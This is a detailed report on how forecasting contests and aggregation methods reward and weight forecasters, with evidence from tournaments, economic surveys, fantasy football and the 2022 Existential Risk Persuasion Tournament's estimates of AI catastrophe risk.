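Witkowski et al. prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), picks the winner by lottery. Each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which then rises or falls by 1/n times the amount their score is above or below the average score of the others. Because this chance rises in proportion to the forecaster's own proper score, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report.

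In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Exaggeration no longer helps, but the winner is chosen almost at random. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing 99 very poor ones would win at most 2% of the time.

For contests with many questions, Witkowski et al. propose I-ELF, a version that runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take a very large number of questions. In the earlier example of a forecaster who is always ten points off on even-odds questions, comparing scores reduces the chance of picking the wrong person to about 2% after 400 questions.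 I-ELF would need about 40,000 questions to reach the same error rate.

I-ELF also assumes that forecasters can learn nothing about one outcome from another, which is doubtful for AI questions that share a cause. Neither version can use the log score, because its penalties are unlimited and a probability of winning must lie between 0 and 1. The calculations are simple enough for a spreadsheet, but an organiser might struggle to explain to a client why the panel's best forecaster lost a lottery. The organiser could award prizes by lottery and still use ordinary scores to set weights, but forecasters who cared about their weight would then have the old incentive to misreport.

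### Predicting other people's forecasts

All these rewards depend on knowing the outcome. For a catastrophe, waiting for the outcome can worsen the incentives as well as delay the reward. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy and whom the firm will pay only if it survives. The adviser earns the most by reporting a risk of zero, because that is the most accurate answer in the only case where the adviser is paid. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of human extinction.

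Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on outcomes. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into separate groups, and asks each person to predict another group's median forecast, with larger rewards for closer predictions. The organiser can score these predictions within days, even on a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other forecasters to work hard and report their best estimates, the best strategy is to do the same.

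They tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, including Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scoring, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower values are better.

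| Reward | Error of central estimates | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on central estimates but slightly worse on the full range, a statistically significant difference. Participants spent about as long on the task under either method.

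This is good evidence that predicting skilled forecasters can motivate careful work when people can't check the answers yet. However, Lehmann argues that it doesn't test the usual form of reciprocal scoring, in which groups of similar skill predict each other. The participants probably saw the superforecasters as a better guide to the truth than their own opinions. The experiment also gave prizes only to the top five in each group, so the Brier group had some incentive to exaggerate. The results may therefore not show how accurate people would be if the organiser paid them by score.

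Agreement with others can also help to identify accurate forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, scored people by comparing their forecasts with those of others, without using outcomes. They then combined the forecasts of roughly the top tenth on each question. Across 14 datasets, this gave more consistently accurate aggregates than four existing methods that also needed no outcomes. An organiser could therefore weight forecasters before they have a track record. But the test used forecasts that had already been collected, so it can't show what people would report if they knew their weight depended on agreement.

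### Lower estimates of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030 in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, compares the median forecasts of all participants with those of the 20% of each group who best predicted others' forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

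| Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

An organiser who kept only the people best at predicting others' forecasts would cut the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about four among superforecasters and about twelve among experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who were better at this gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI.

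One explanation is that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also good forecasters. Hadshar cites evidence that they tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, and says that a similar link over long horizons would justify giving their lower estimates more weight. No one has yet shown that the link extends that far, and the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

Another possible explanation is that superforecasters knew what their colleagues thought. They scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

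People also tend to assume that others share their views, which could produce the same pattern whoever is right about the risk. For example, everyone's guess about the group's median might fall halfway between the true median and their own forecast. If the median is 1%, someone who forecasts 1% would then guess it exactly, while someone who forecasts 20% would guess 10.5% and score poorly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people with strong concerns about AI risk did overestimate others' long-range forecasts of it. This error about other people's opinions doesn't establish that their own forecasts were wrong.

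### Whether the method rewards agreement

Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as a group version of a simpler game, in which two players look at a picture and earn a reward if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A forecaster with unusual knowledge about AI faces the same choice, and that knowledge is often what the organiser most needs.

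Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that large teams can make private information rare. If each of the fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the reward depends on the team's median. On average five of the fifty would find the article, and unless they persuaded many of the others, the median would hardly move. In the 2022 tournament, both sides' views were largely unchanged after four months of discussion. The reply also depends on people being free to share what they know, and someone who works at an AI company may not be.

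Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may also settle on an easy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once each expects the others to give a particular answer, none of them gains by giving a different one. The proposed solution is to include at least one person who everyone knows will do the careful work. That makes 500 million the only stable answer, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same number. The tournament gives little reason to expect such agreement on AI risk.

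The experimental evidence on such rewards is mixed. Lehmann cites a study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, players earned money when their reports matched according to a set formula, and they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. That game was unusually easy to manipulate, since people played it repeatedly, they had only two possible reports, and honesty took no effort.

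Proponents of reciprocal scoring try to guard against shared bias by choosing forecasters with strong track records. But if those forecasters earned their records on short-run questions and share a mistaken view of AI, the method rewards newcomers for predicting the mistake, and there is no outcome to correct it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call the scores a "silver standard" and propose testing them against questions that do resolve, for example by checking how well predictions of other people's forecasts anticipate events a year or two later.

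Asking people for both their own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts, as the tournament did, lets a dissenter report 20% and still earn the full reward for predicting that others will say 1%. This protects dissenters only as long as the organiser doesn't weight forecasts by reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers. If people with unusual views are worse at predicting those answers, such weighting would reduce the influence of their forecasts, even if those forecasts were honest.

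## Tests of weighted against unweighted forecasts

Misleading early scores and distorted reports would matter less if weighted forecasts were still more accurate. Researchers have tested this with geopolitical tournaments, economic surveys and fantasy football, and weighted forecasts have usually been more accurate than unweighted ones. The gain ranges from about 1% to more than 60%, depending on how the researchers set the weights and what they compared the weighted forecasts with.

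In a fair test, researchers fix the weights before the scored questions resolve. Some researchers instead use leave-one-out testing. They set one question aside, calculate the weights from all the others, score the aggregate forecast on the question they set aside, and repeat this for every question. This prevents a question from influencing its own weights, but the weights can still depend on questions that resolved later, whose outcomes a real organiser would not yet have known.

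### What each person adds to the crowd

Some of the largest gains from weighting come from a method that scores each forecaster by how much worse the crowd would do without them, rather than by their individual accuracy. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) calls this the forecaster's contribution.

1. Score the crowd's mean forecast on each resolved question.
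2. Remove one forecaster, recalculate the mean and score it again.
3. Average the difference over all the questions that person answered. A positive contribution means the crowd did better with them than without them.
4. On new questions, ignore everyone whose contribution is zero or negative, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of a cyberattack at 1% and the tenth says 20%. Including the dissenter raises the mean forecast from 1% to 2.9%. This improves the crowd's Brier score by 0.037 if the attack comes and worsens it by 0.0007 if it doesn't, so the gain from one attack offsets the losses from about fifty questions without one. If such attacks happen 3% of the time, the dissenter will have the worst Brier score on the panel in the long run but contribute the most to the crowd's accuracy, because everyone else's forecast is too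 low.

Budescu and Chen expected this method to work better than ordinary scores because forecasters share so much information. On most questions nearly all of them do well or nearly all do badly, so their own scores differ little. Forecasters stand out when they are right and the crowd is wrong.

The first test used forecasts from a public website where 1,233 volunteers predicted events in politics, policy, business, military affairs and the economy, with deadlines from three days to six months away. Budescu and Chen analyzed 104 events and the 420 people who had forecast at least ten of them. They set the weights by the leave-one-out method. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores.

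| Aggregate | Mean | Median question | Worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of all 420 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| The 220 best scorers, weighted by their own past scores | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Plain mean of the 220 or so with positive contributions | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The same people, weighted by contribution | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

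Contribution weights reduced the mean error by 28%. Budescu and Chen estimate that about 60% of that gain came from excluding some forecasters and the rest from weighting those who remained. Ordinary track-record weighting made the aggregate worse. The version that used only the best scorers beat the plain mean on the median question but failed badly on a few others. For a ministry worried about disasters, a slightly better forecast on a typical question would not make up for those failures.

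These events were probably not rare. If only 3% of them had happened, forecasting 0% for every event would have scored 0.03, while the plain mean scored 0.16.

Budescu and Chen then tested the method on 90 new events, posted between January and April 2012. They used the 104 earlier events to set the initial weights and updated them after each outcome. The weighted aggregate beat the plain mean on 71 of the 90 events. They report an improvement of 39%, but the mean scores they give imply 26%, which is still a large gain for weights set before the outcomes were known. On the 16 economic questions, however, weighting worsened the mean Brier score from 0.16 to 0.21. Sixteen questions are too few to show that weighting would always fail on economic questions.

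### When the skill is missing or local

Their second study used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give probabilities for different ranges of inflation and economic growth. It covered forecasts about nine months ahead in each of 52 quarters from 1999 to 2011, and each year's weights were based only on earlier years. Contribution weights reduced the error by 7% for inflation and 2% for growth, but the weighted growth forecast still did worse than giving all seven ranges equal probability.

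Skill at forecasting inflation and skill at forecasting growth were also only weakly related. For 59% of the forecasters, the contributions to the two forecasts were both positive or both negative, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Yet inflation and growth are part of the same economy, and the same people forecast both in the same survey. An organiser who uses forecasters' records on elections to weight their forecasts about AI is assuming that skill carries over between much less similar subjects.

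The inflation data also show that selecting forecasters by their own scores can exclude useful ones. Of the 76 people who made at least ten forecasts, 15 had worse average scores than someone would get by giving every range equal probability, yet they improved the crowd's forecast in 63% of quarters. Some did badly at first and well later, and others the reverse. Budescu and Chen suggest that these people relied on signals that were informative only at certain times.

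Part of the method's advantage may come from correcting the plain mean's tendency to be too cautious. Events the crowd puts at 70%, for example, might happen 90% of the time. A forecaster who habitually gave such events 85% would then have a positive contribution, even if they knew nothing the others didn't. An organiser could get some of the same gain without concentrating influence by extremising the plain mean (moving it towards 0% or 100%). Budescu and Chen did not include an extremised mean in their comparisons.

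The formula can also give a useful forecaster too much weight. In the example with ten forecasters, if attacks happen 3% of the time, the plain mean of 2.9% is almost exactly right. But after enough outcomes the dissenter would have over 99% of the weight, and the aggregate would be 19.9%. The dissenter gains this weight because their forecast improved the mean when it counted for a tenth, which doesn't justify using almost nothing else. A larger and more varied panel would weaken the effect. Still, when Budescu and Chen reduced the inflation panel to its six best contributors, a plain mean of the six beat a weighted one.

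### A larger tournament

The method did well again on data from the Good Judgment Project, where some forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Some also had training in probability, and in the second year some teams had professional coaches. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the method worked better when forecasters had gained expertise from training or teamwork. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) gives scores for each group. The table shows how much each kind of weighting reduced error compared with the group's plain mean.

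| Group | Weighted by own past scores | Weighted by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, individuals without training | 23% | 51% |
| 2012–13, individuals with training | 24% | 64% |
| 2012–13, teams without training | 28% | 48% |
| 2012–13, teams with training | 30% | 60% |
| 2013–14, individuals without training | 20% | 38% |
| 2013–14, individuals with training | 18% | 29% |
| 2013–14, teams without coaches | 8% | 10% |
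| 2013–14, teams with coaches | −1% | 11% |

Each group had between 80 and 157 members who had answered at least 20 questions. There were about 56 scored questions in the first year and 86 in the second, judging from the percentages of questions on which weighting won. Most resolved within weeks or months. The researchers cross-validated the past-score weights, so later outcomes could have influenced the weights, and the gains may be somewhat overstated.

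Here, weighting people by their own past scores helped in seven of the eight groups, so its failure on the earlier website does not hold generally. The case for weighting by ordinary track records is therefore stronger than the website study alone suggests.

The gains were smallest for the teams in the second year, whose unweighted means were already very accurate. People who discuss a question also tend to make similar forecasts, which leaves less for any set of weights to improve. Contribution weights still performed well when the researchers added hypothetical saboteurs to the data. That is reassuring about deliberate manipulation, but a saboteur is easier to detect than a forecaster who shifts every answer slightly towards the consensus.

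### How long skill lasts

Weighting by past scores works only if good forecasters stay good. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* tested this in a later tournament run by the same US intelligence research agency. In the first season, 326 volunteers forecast 188 geopolitical questions that stayed open for 68 days on average. The correlation between forecasters' skill on the early half of the questions and their skill on the late half was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the measure of skill. In the second season, with 547 paid online workers and 398 questions, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.66.

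These figures show real persistence, but luck could still play a large part. If skill follows a bell curve, someone who was one standard deviation above average in the early half has about a 61% chance of beating an average forecaster in the late half when the correlation is 0.36, and a 73% chance when it is 0.66. The correlations may differ between seasons mostly because the volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, while the paid workers answered 55.

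When few questions have resolved, other information can predict forecasters' later accuracy better than their past accuracy does. In the first season, the number of forecasts people had made was a better predictor than their scores until about 40 questions had resolved. People who make more forecasts on the same questions are updating more often, which other studies have linked to accuracy. In the second season, when everyone had to forecast regularly, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

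The study then fixed weights in advance and tested them on new questions. The table shows the results on the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score.

| Basis for the weights | First season, 64 questions | Second season, 98 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Track record | 0.238 to 0.251 | 0.323 to 0.324 |
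| Both | 0.236 to 0.242 | 0.325 |

Weighting by track record reduced the error by up to 12% in the first season and about 5% in the second. In the first season, weighting by test results did almost as well without using anyone's past accuracy, which may be the most useful result for AI. The researchers needed some outcomes to learn which test results mattered, but they didn't need a record for each individual. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) had found similar links between such traits and accuracy in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covered 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years.

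An organiser could therefore give some extra weight to a careful reasoner who has never made a scored forecast about AI. However, the evidence linking test results to accuracy comes from questions that lasted two or three months, and nobody has shown that the link holds for questions about 2040. In the second season, using the tests alone reduced the error by only 2%.

### Choosing a small group

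Selecting a few forecasters by track record is simpler than weighting all of them, but the results depend heavily on how many the organiser selects. Choosing only the latest winner is risky. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel in the second half of 2005. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, reports that in the next six months he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation, on a panel of about fifty.

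They propose taking the unweighted mean of the estimates from the three to six people with the best records. They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and on professional forecasts of six US economic indicators, made six months ahead between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people only by earlier results. The table shows how much lower each strategy's error was than a typical individual's. The results for small groups are averaged over sizes from two to ten.

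| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Best person last time | 12% | 15% |
| Best person over the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| Small group, best last time | 34% | 26% |
| Small group, best over the whole record | 42% | 24% |

Small groups clearly beat the single best person, but their advantage over the whole panel was modest and not always statistically significant. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), the published version of this work, extended the analysis to 90 data sets and found that groups of five did well in a wide range of settings. All these tests involved estimating quantities, so they don't show whether five good forecasters would notice a rare danger that only a sixth forecaster understood.

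People who defer to forecasters informally tend to rely on too few of them. Mannes and colleagues paid 80 students to forecast interest rates over 24 rounds by relying on a panel of eleven economists from the *Journal*'s surveys. When the students had to choose between one economist and the mean of all eleven, they picked one economist 80% of the time. When they could choose any number, they mostly chose small groups, most often two people. Only 16 of the 80 did better than they would have by always using the whole panel. Relying on the two most recent leaders gave a slightly larger error than averaging all eleven, while relying on the top six gave a slightly smaller one.

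The largest test of selection used fantasy football, in which participants called managers pick real players and earn points from those players' performances. Each week, a manager also names one player as captain. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri ranked 61,635 managers with a formula based on earlier seasons. They then counted the votes for captain in each week of the 38-week 2012–13 season and recorded how many points the most popular choice earned.

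The whole crowd's choices earned about 280 points, compared with 212 for a typical manager's. Any group of top-ranked managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300. Yet 93% of those 10,000 earned less than 300 with their own choices, so the gain came from combining good managers' choices. Weighting the managers' votes added little.

A lead of 20 points over a season is modest, since a striker who scores three goals in one match can earn about 17. The groups also overlap, so their similar results are not independent evidence. But Goldstein and colleagues give a plausible reason why smaller groups should do better. In their model, the best manager picks the better of two players 80% of the time, and each manager further down the ranking is closer to guessing. A majority vote is most accurate with the top 61 managers. Beyond that, new voters add more noise than information, and a vote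 of 10,000 is less reliable than the best manager alone.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that prediction markets and polls are equally good at identifying elite forecasters, so organisers can use either.

### A much smaller gap on Metaculus

Metaculus is a harder test for weighting because its Community Prediction is already strong. In 2021, the weighted Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score 0.001 better than the Community Prediction's, an improvement of about 1%. Users' reputations came only from questions that had already resolved, so this was much closer to a real test than leave-one-out weighting. But the Metaculus Prediction was also extremised, so even this gain may not come from the weights.

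The Metaculus post that explains the algorithm also compares the median of the whole community with groups made up only of the site's best forecasters. The community median generally did better, although the gap could be small when the group was large and well chosen. This conflicts with the football result, possibly because a median already filters out much of the noise that selection would remove. Neither comparison separates rare events from common ones, and the questions varied widely in subject and length.

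### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, designed the classical model for experts who have no track record. The method, set out in his 1991 book, uses a test in place of the record.

1. An analyst collects perhaps ten questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
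3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product sets the expert's weight on the real questions.
5. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst can choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast do best on the test questions.

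The calibration score falls steeply as an expert's ranges miss more answers. Suppose one expert's ranges miss two of the ten answers, one on each side, and another's miss four, two on each side. If the remaining answers split evenly above and below each expert's middle values, the usual formula gives scores of 0.83 and 0.10. If both experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about eight times the second's weight, and the effective number of sources is 1.2. But an expert whose ranges miss 20% of answers in the long run has a 12% chance of missing four or more out of ten.

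Budescu and Chen cite two comparisons, by Robert Clemen in 2008 and by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng in 2009, in which Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert. Abigail Colson and Cooke himself ran a fuller test in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They took 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the remaining 20%. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

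The weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored better overall because their ranges were about twice as informative. Narrower ranges might suit an engineer choosing between designs, but a planner worried about catastrophe could reasonably prefer wider ranges that contain the true value more often.

Another weakness is that these studies score forecasts on the test questions, not on the ones the client cares about. Analysts usually turn to experts because they can't observe the real answer, so they rarely learn whether the weights helped. According to Budescu and Chen, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick argue that such weights tend to favour a few people too heavily. This can produce extreme forecasts, and it does the most harm when skill on the test poorly predicts skill on the real questions.

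*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* adapted Cooke's approach to a quiz of 50 true-or-false questions about politics, in which people also stated their confidence. Overconfidence on the quiz had a correlation of only about −0.15 with forecasting skill. The quiz was not very reliable and was much cruder than Cooke's full method, so this result is more evidence against careless test questions than against Cooke's model.

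### Whether AI risk has suitable test questions

Some parts of an AI risk estimate can be tested. An organiser could ask the experts consulted for SaferAI's cyberattack models how many tasks from an unpublished hacking test a new AI system will solve, or how much time it saves professional testers in an experiment with unreleased results. The correct answers would be known within weeks, and the questions resemble those these experts already answer about the early steps of an attack.

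The later steps are much harder to test. The damage from a successful attack depends on how defenders, insurers and governments respond, and no hacking test measures that. There are no past cases of losing control over an advanced AI system from which to draw questions. Someone who predicts test results well may still know little about power grids. In the inflation and growth forecasts, contributions carried over poorly even between closely related quantities.

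Suitable questions would also go out of date quickly. An accurate sense of what last year's systems could do may still mislead an expert about next year's. Because the field is small, some experts may already have seen results that the organiser believes are secret.

Test questions therefore seem good enough to identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, but not good enough to justify giving one or two people most of the weight on catastrophic risk. An organiser could check how far good performance on one subject carries over to another by using two sets of questions, one about what models can do and one about losses from recent cyber incidents that insurers have not yet published. If the experts who did well on the first set did no better than others on the second, the organiser would have good reason to weight experts separately for each step.

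### Where weighting won

The table brings together the main probability forecasts for which researchers compared weighted and equally weighted means.

| Test | Outcomes scored | Horizon | How the weights were set | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and Chen, website | 104 | 3 days to 6 months | Leave-one-out | 28% |
| Budescu and Chen, new events | 90 | Up to 6 months | In advance | 26% |
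| Budescu and Chen, inflation | 48 | 9 months | In advance | 7% |
| Budescu and Chen, growth | 48 | 9 months | In advance | 2% |
| Good Judgment Project, by contribution | About 56 and 86 | Weeks or months | Partly cross-validated | 10% to 64% |
| *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, first season | 64 | About 10 weeks | In advance | 7% to 12% |
| *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, second season | 98 | About 12 weeks | In advance | 4% to 5% |

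In tests where researchers clearly fixed the weights in advance, weighting reduced forecast error by between 2% and 26%. All of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and none of the results isolates rare events. The gains were largest in open crowds of volunteers, where many people had little useful information to add, and smallest where the unweighted aggregate was already good or where nobody had much skill. A panel of AI specialists could resemble either of the last two cases.

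The successful methods also kept many forecasters, giving positive weights to about 220 on the website and about 36 in the inflation survey. When Budescu and Chen cut the inflation group to fewer than three forecasters, it did worse than the unweighted mean of all forecasters in the survey. These results are much stronger evidence for removing the weakest forecasters than for deferring to the single best one.

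The organisers also kept scoring forecasters whose weight was zero. As long as excluded forecasters keep submitting forecasts, the organisers can calculate what they would have added, so someone who did badly early can be included again. Budescu and Chen simulated this with 60 events and 90 forecasters. A third of the forecasters watched only one signal, a third watched only another, and a third watched both. Both signals mattered for the first 20 events, only the first signal for the next 20, and only the second for the last 20.

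By that last stage, people who watched only the second signal made up 45% of those with positive weights, although the first 40 events had given them no advantage. Weights based on people's own past scores adjusted less well. Early errors in this simulation were partly corrected, but this took up to 20 outcomes. The website behind the first study posted 15 to 20 questions a month, so it could supply that many outcomes within a few months. At two AI outcomes a year, the same correction would take up to ten years.

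## How forecasts about AI and the distant future have scored

Nearly all the tests that favour weighting used questions that resolved within a year, and few of those questions were about technology. Since 2022, a record of scored AI forecasts has built up, and one study scored geopolitical forecasts 25 years after they were made. Both provide evidence on whether people who forecast one kind of question well also do well on other kinds.

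### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about outcomes under three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more away. The organisers wanted to learn over the coming decades whether forecasters who are more accurate on the early questions are also more accurate on the later ones.

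Over four stages, participants gave probabilities and wrote out their reasons, discussed these in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and revised them. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions up to 2030, used reciprocal scoring for later ones, and gave prizes for good explanations.

The groups disagreed most about AI. The table adds earlier dates to Hadshar's median estimates of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

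| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The groups' 2030 forecasts differ by a factor of 35, but they will do little to show which group is more accurate. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, Bayesian weighting will move the odds towards the superforecasters by about 0.3%.

The two groups differed in more than their track records. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap in risk estimates may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months on the project.

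Karger and colleagues suggest that the discussions changed so few minds because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback, as on questions about 2100. Some participants blamed practical problems, such as hastily written notes, anonymous teammates, and replies that took more than a week to arrive.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a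 gap that size means a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. On these questions, an organiser would have gained far more from combining forecasts than from working out which group to trust. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Some selection was therefore worthwhile, but selecting people for their past scores rather than their knowledge made little difference.

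Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. If the organisers had entered the no-change rule as a contestant and weighted everyone by overall score, however, they would have given a high weight to forecasts that AI will never improve.

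That rule would have failed badly on AI, since language models did much better than either group expected. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters, who had been further off on AI, were closer on both climate questions. An organiser who had responded to the AI results by raising every forecast of technical progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

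The tournament's most direct test of track-record weighting compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would not have consistently raised or lowered the estimate of AI risk.

That result is weaker than it looks. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage one reader quoted from the tournament's report. People who make similar forecasts for 2024 will get similar scores, even if one of them is badly wrong about 2100. The sample was also small. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily produce an estimate of zero, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill.

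Forecasters with good track records don't always give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety, a forecasting team known for doing well in competitions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Takeover is a different event from the death of a tenth of humanity, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who wanted to defer to proven forecasters could have found one group that estimated about 2% and another that estimated 25%.

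### Reweighting the groups after four surprises

The AI questions show how much a few outcomes can change a set of weights. Three were about language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome.

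| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If each group is treated as one forecaster and scored with the log score at a learning rate of 1, each outcome multiplies the odds on the experts by the ratio in the last column. Together the four outcomes multiply the odds by about 65. The next table applies this factor to several starting weights and shows how the weighted mean of the two groups' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 changes.

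| Superforecasters to experts, before | After | Catastrophe estimate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 2 to 98 | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| 90 to 10 | 12 to 88 | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| 99 to 1 | 60 to 40 | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| 22,000 to 1 | 340 to 1 | 2.13% | 2.16% |

An organiser who began by weighting the superforecasters over the experts 90 to 10 would have ended up strongly favouring the experts. With the lead of 22,000 to 1 from the earlier example, the same evidence would have changed the estimate by only 0.03 percentage points, so the early lead would have kept the old view in place despite the evidence against it. It would have taken about ten outcomes like these to put the experts ahead. A minimum weight of 1% for the experts, set beforehand, would have nearly tripled the estimate.

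However, the factor of 65 exaggerates how much anyone learned, because the three tests measure related abilities and progress in language models drove the results on all of them. If the four outcomes carried only as much information as one typical outcome, the factor would be 2.8, the weights would move from 90:10 to 76:24, and the catastrophe estimate would rise to 4.5%. Switching to the Brier score with the same learning rate would also lower the factor for the four outcomes, to 2.6.

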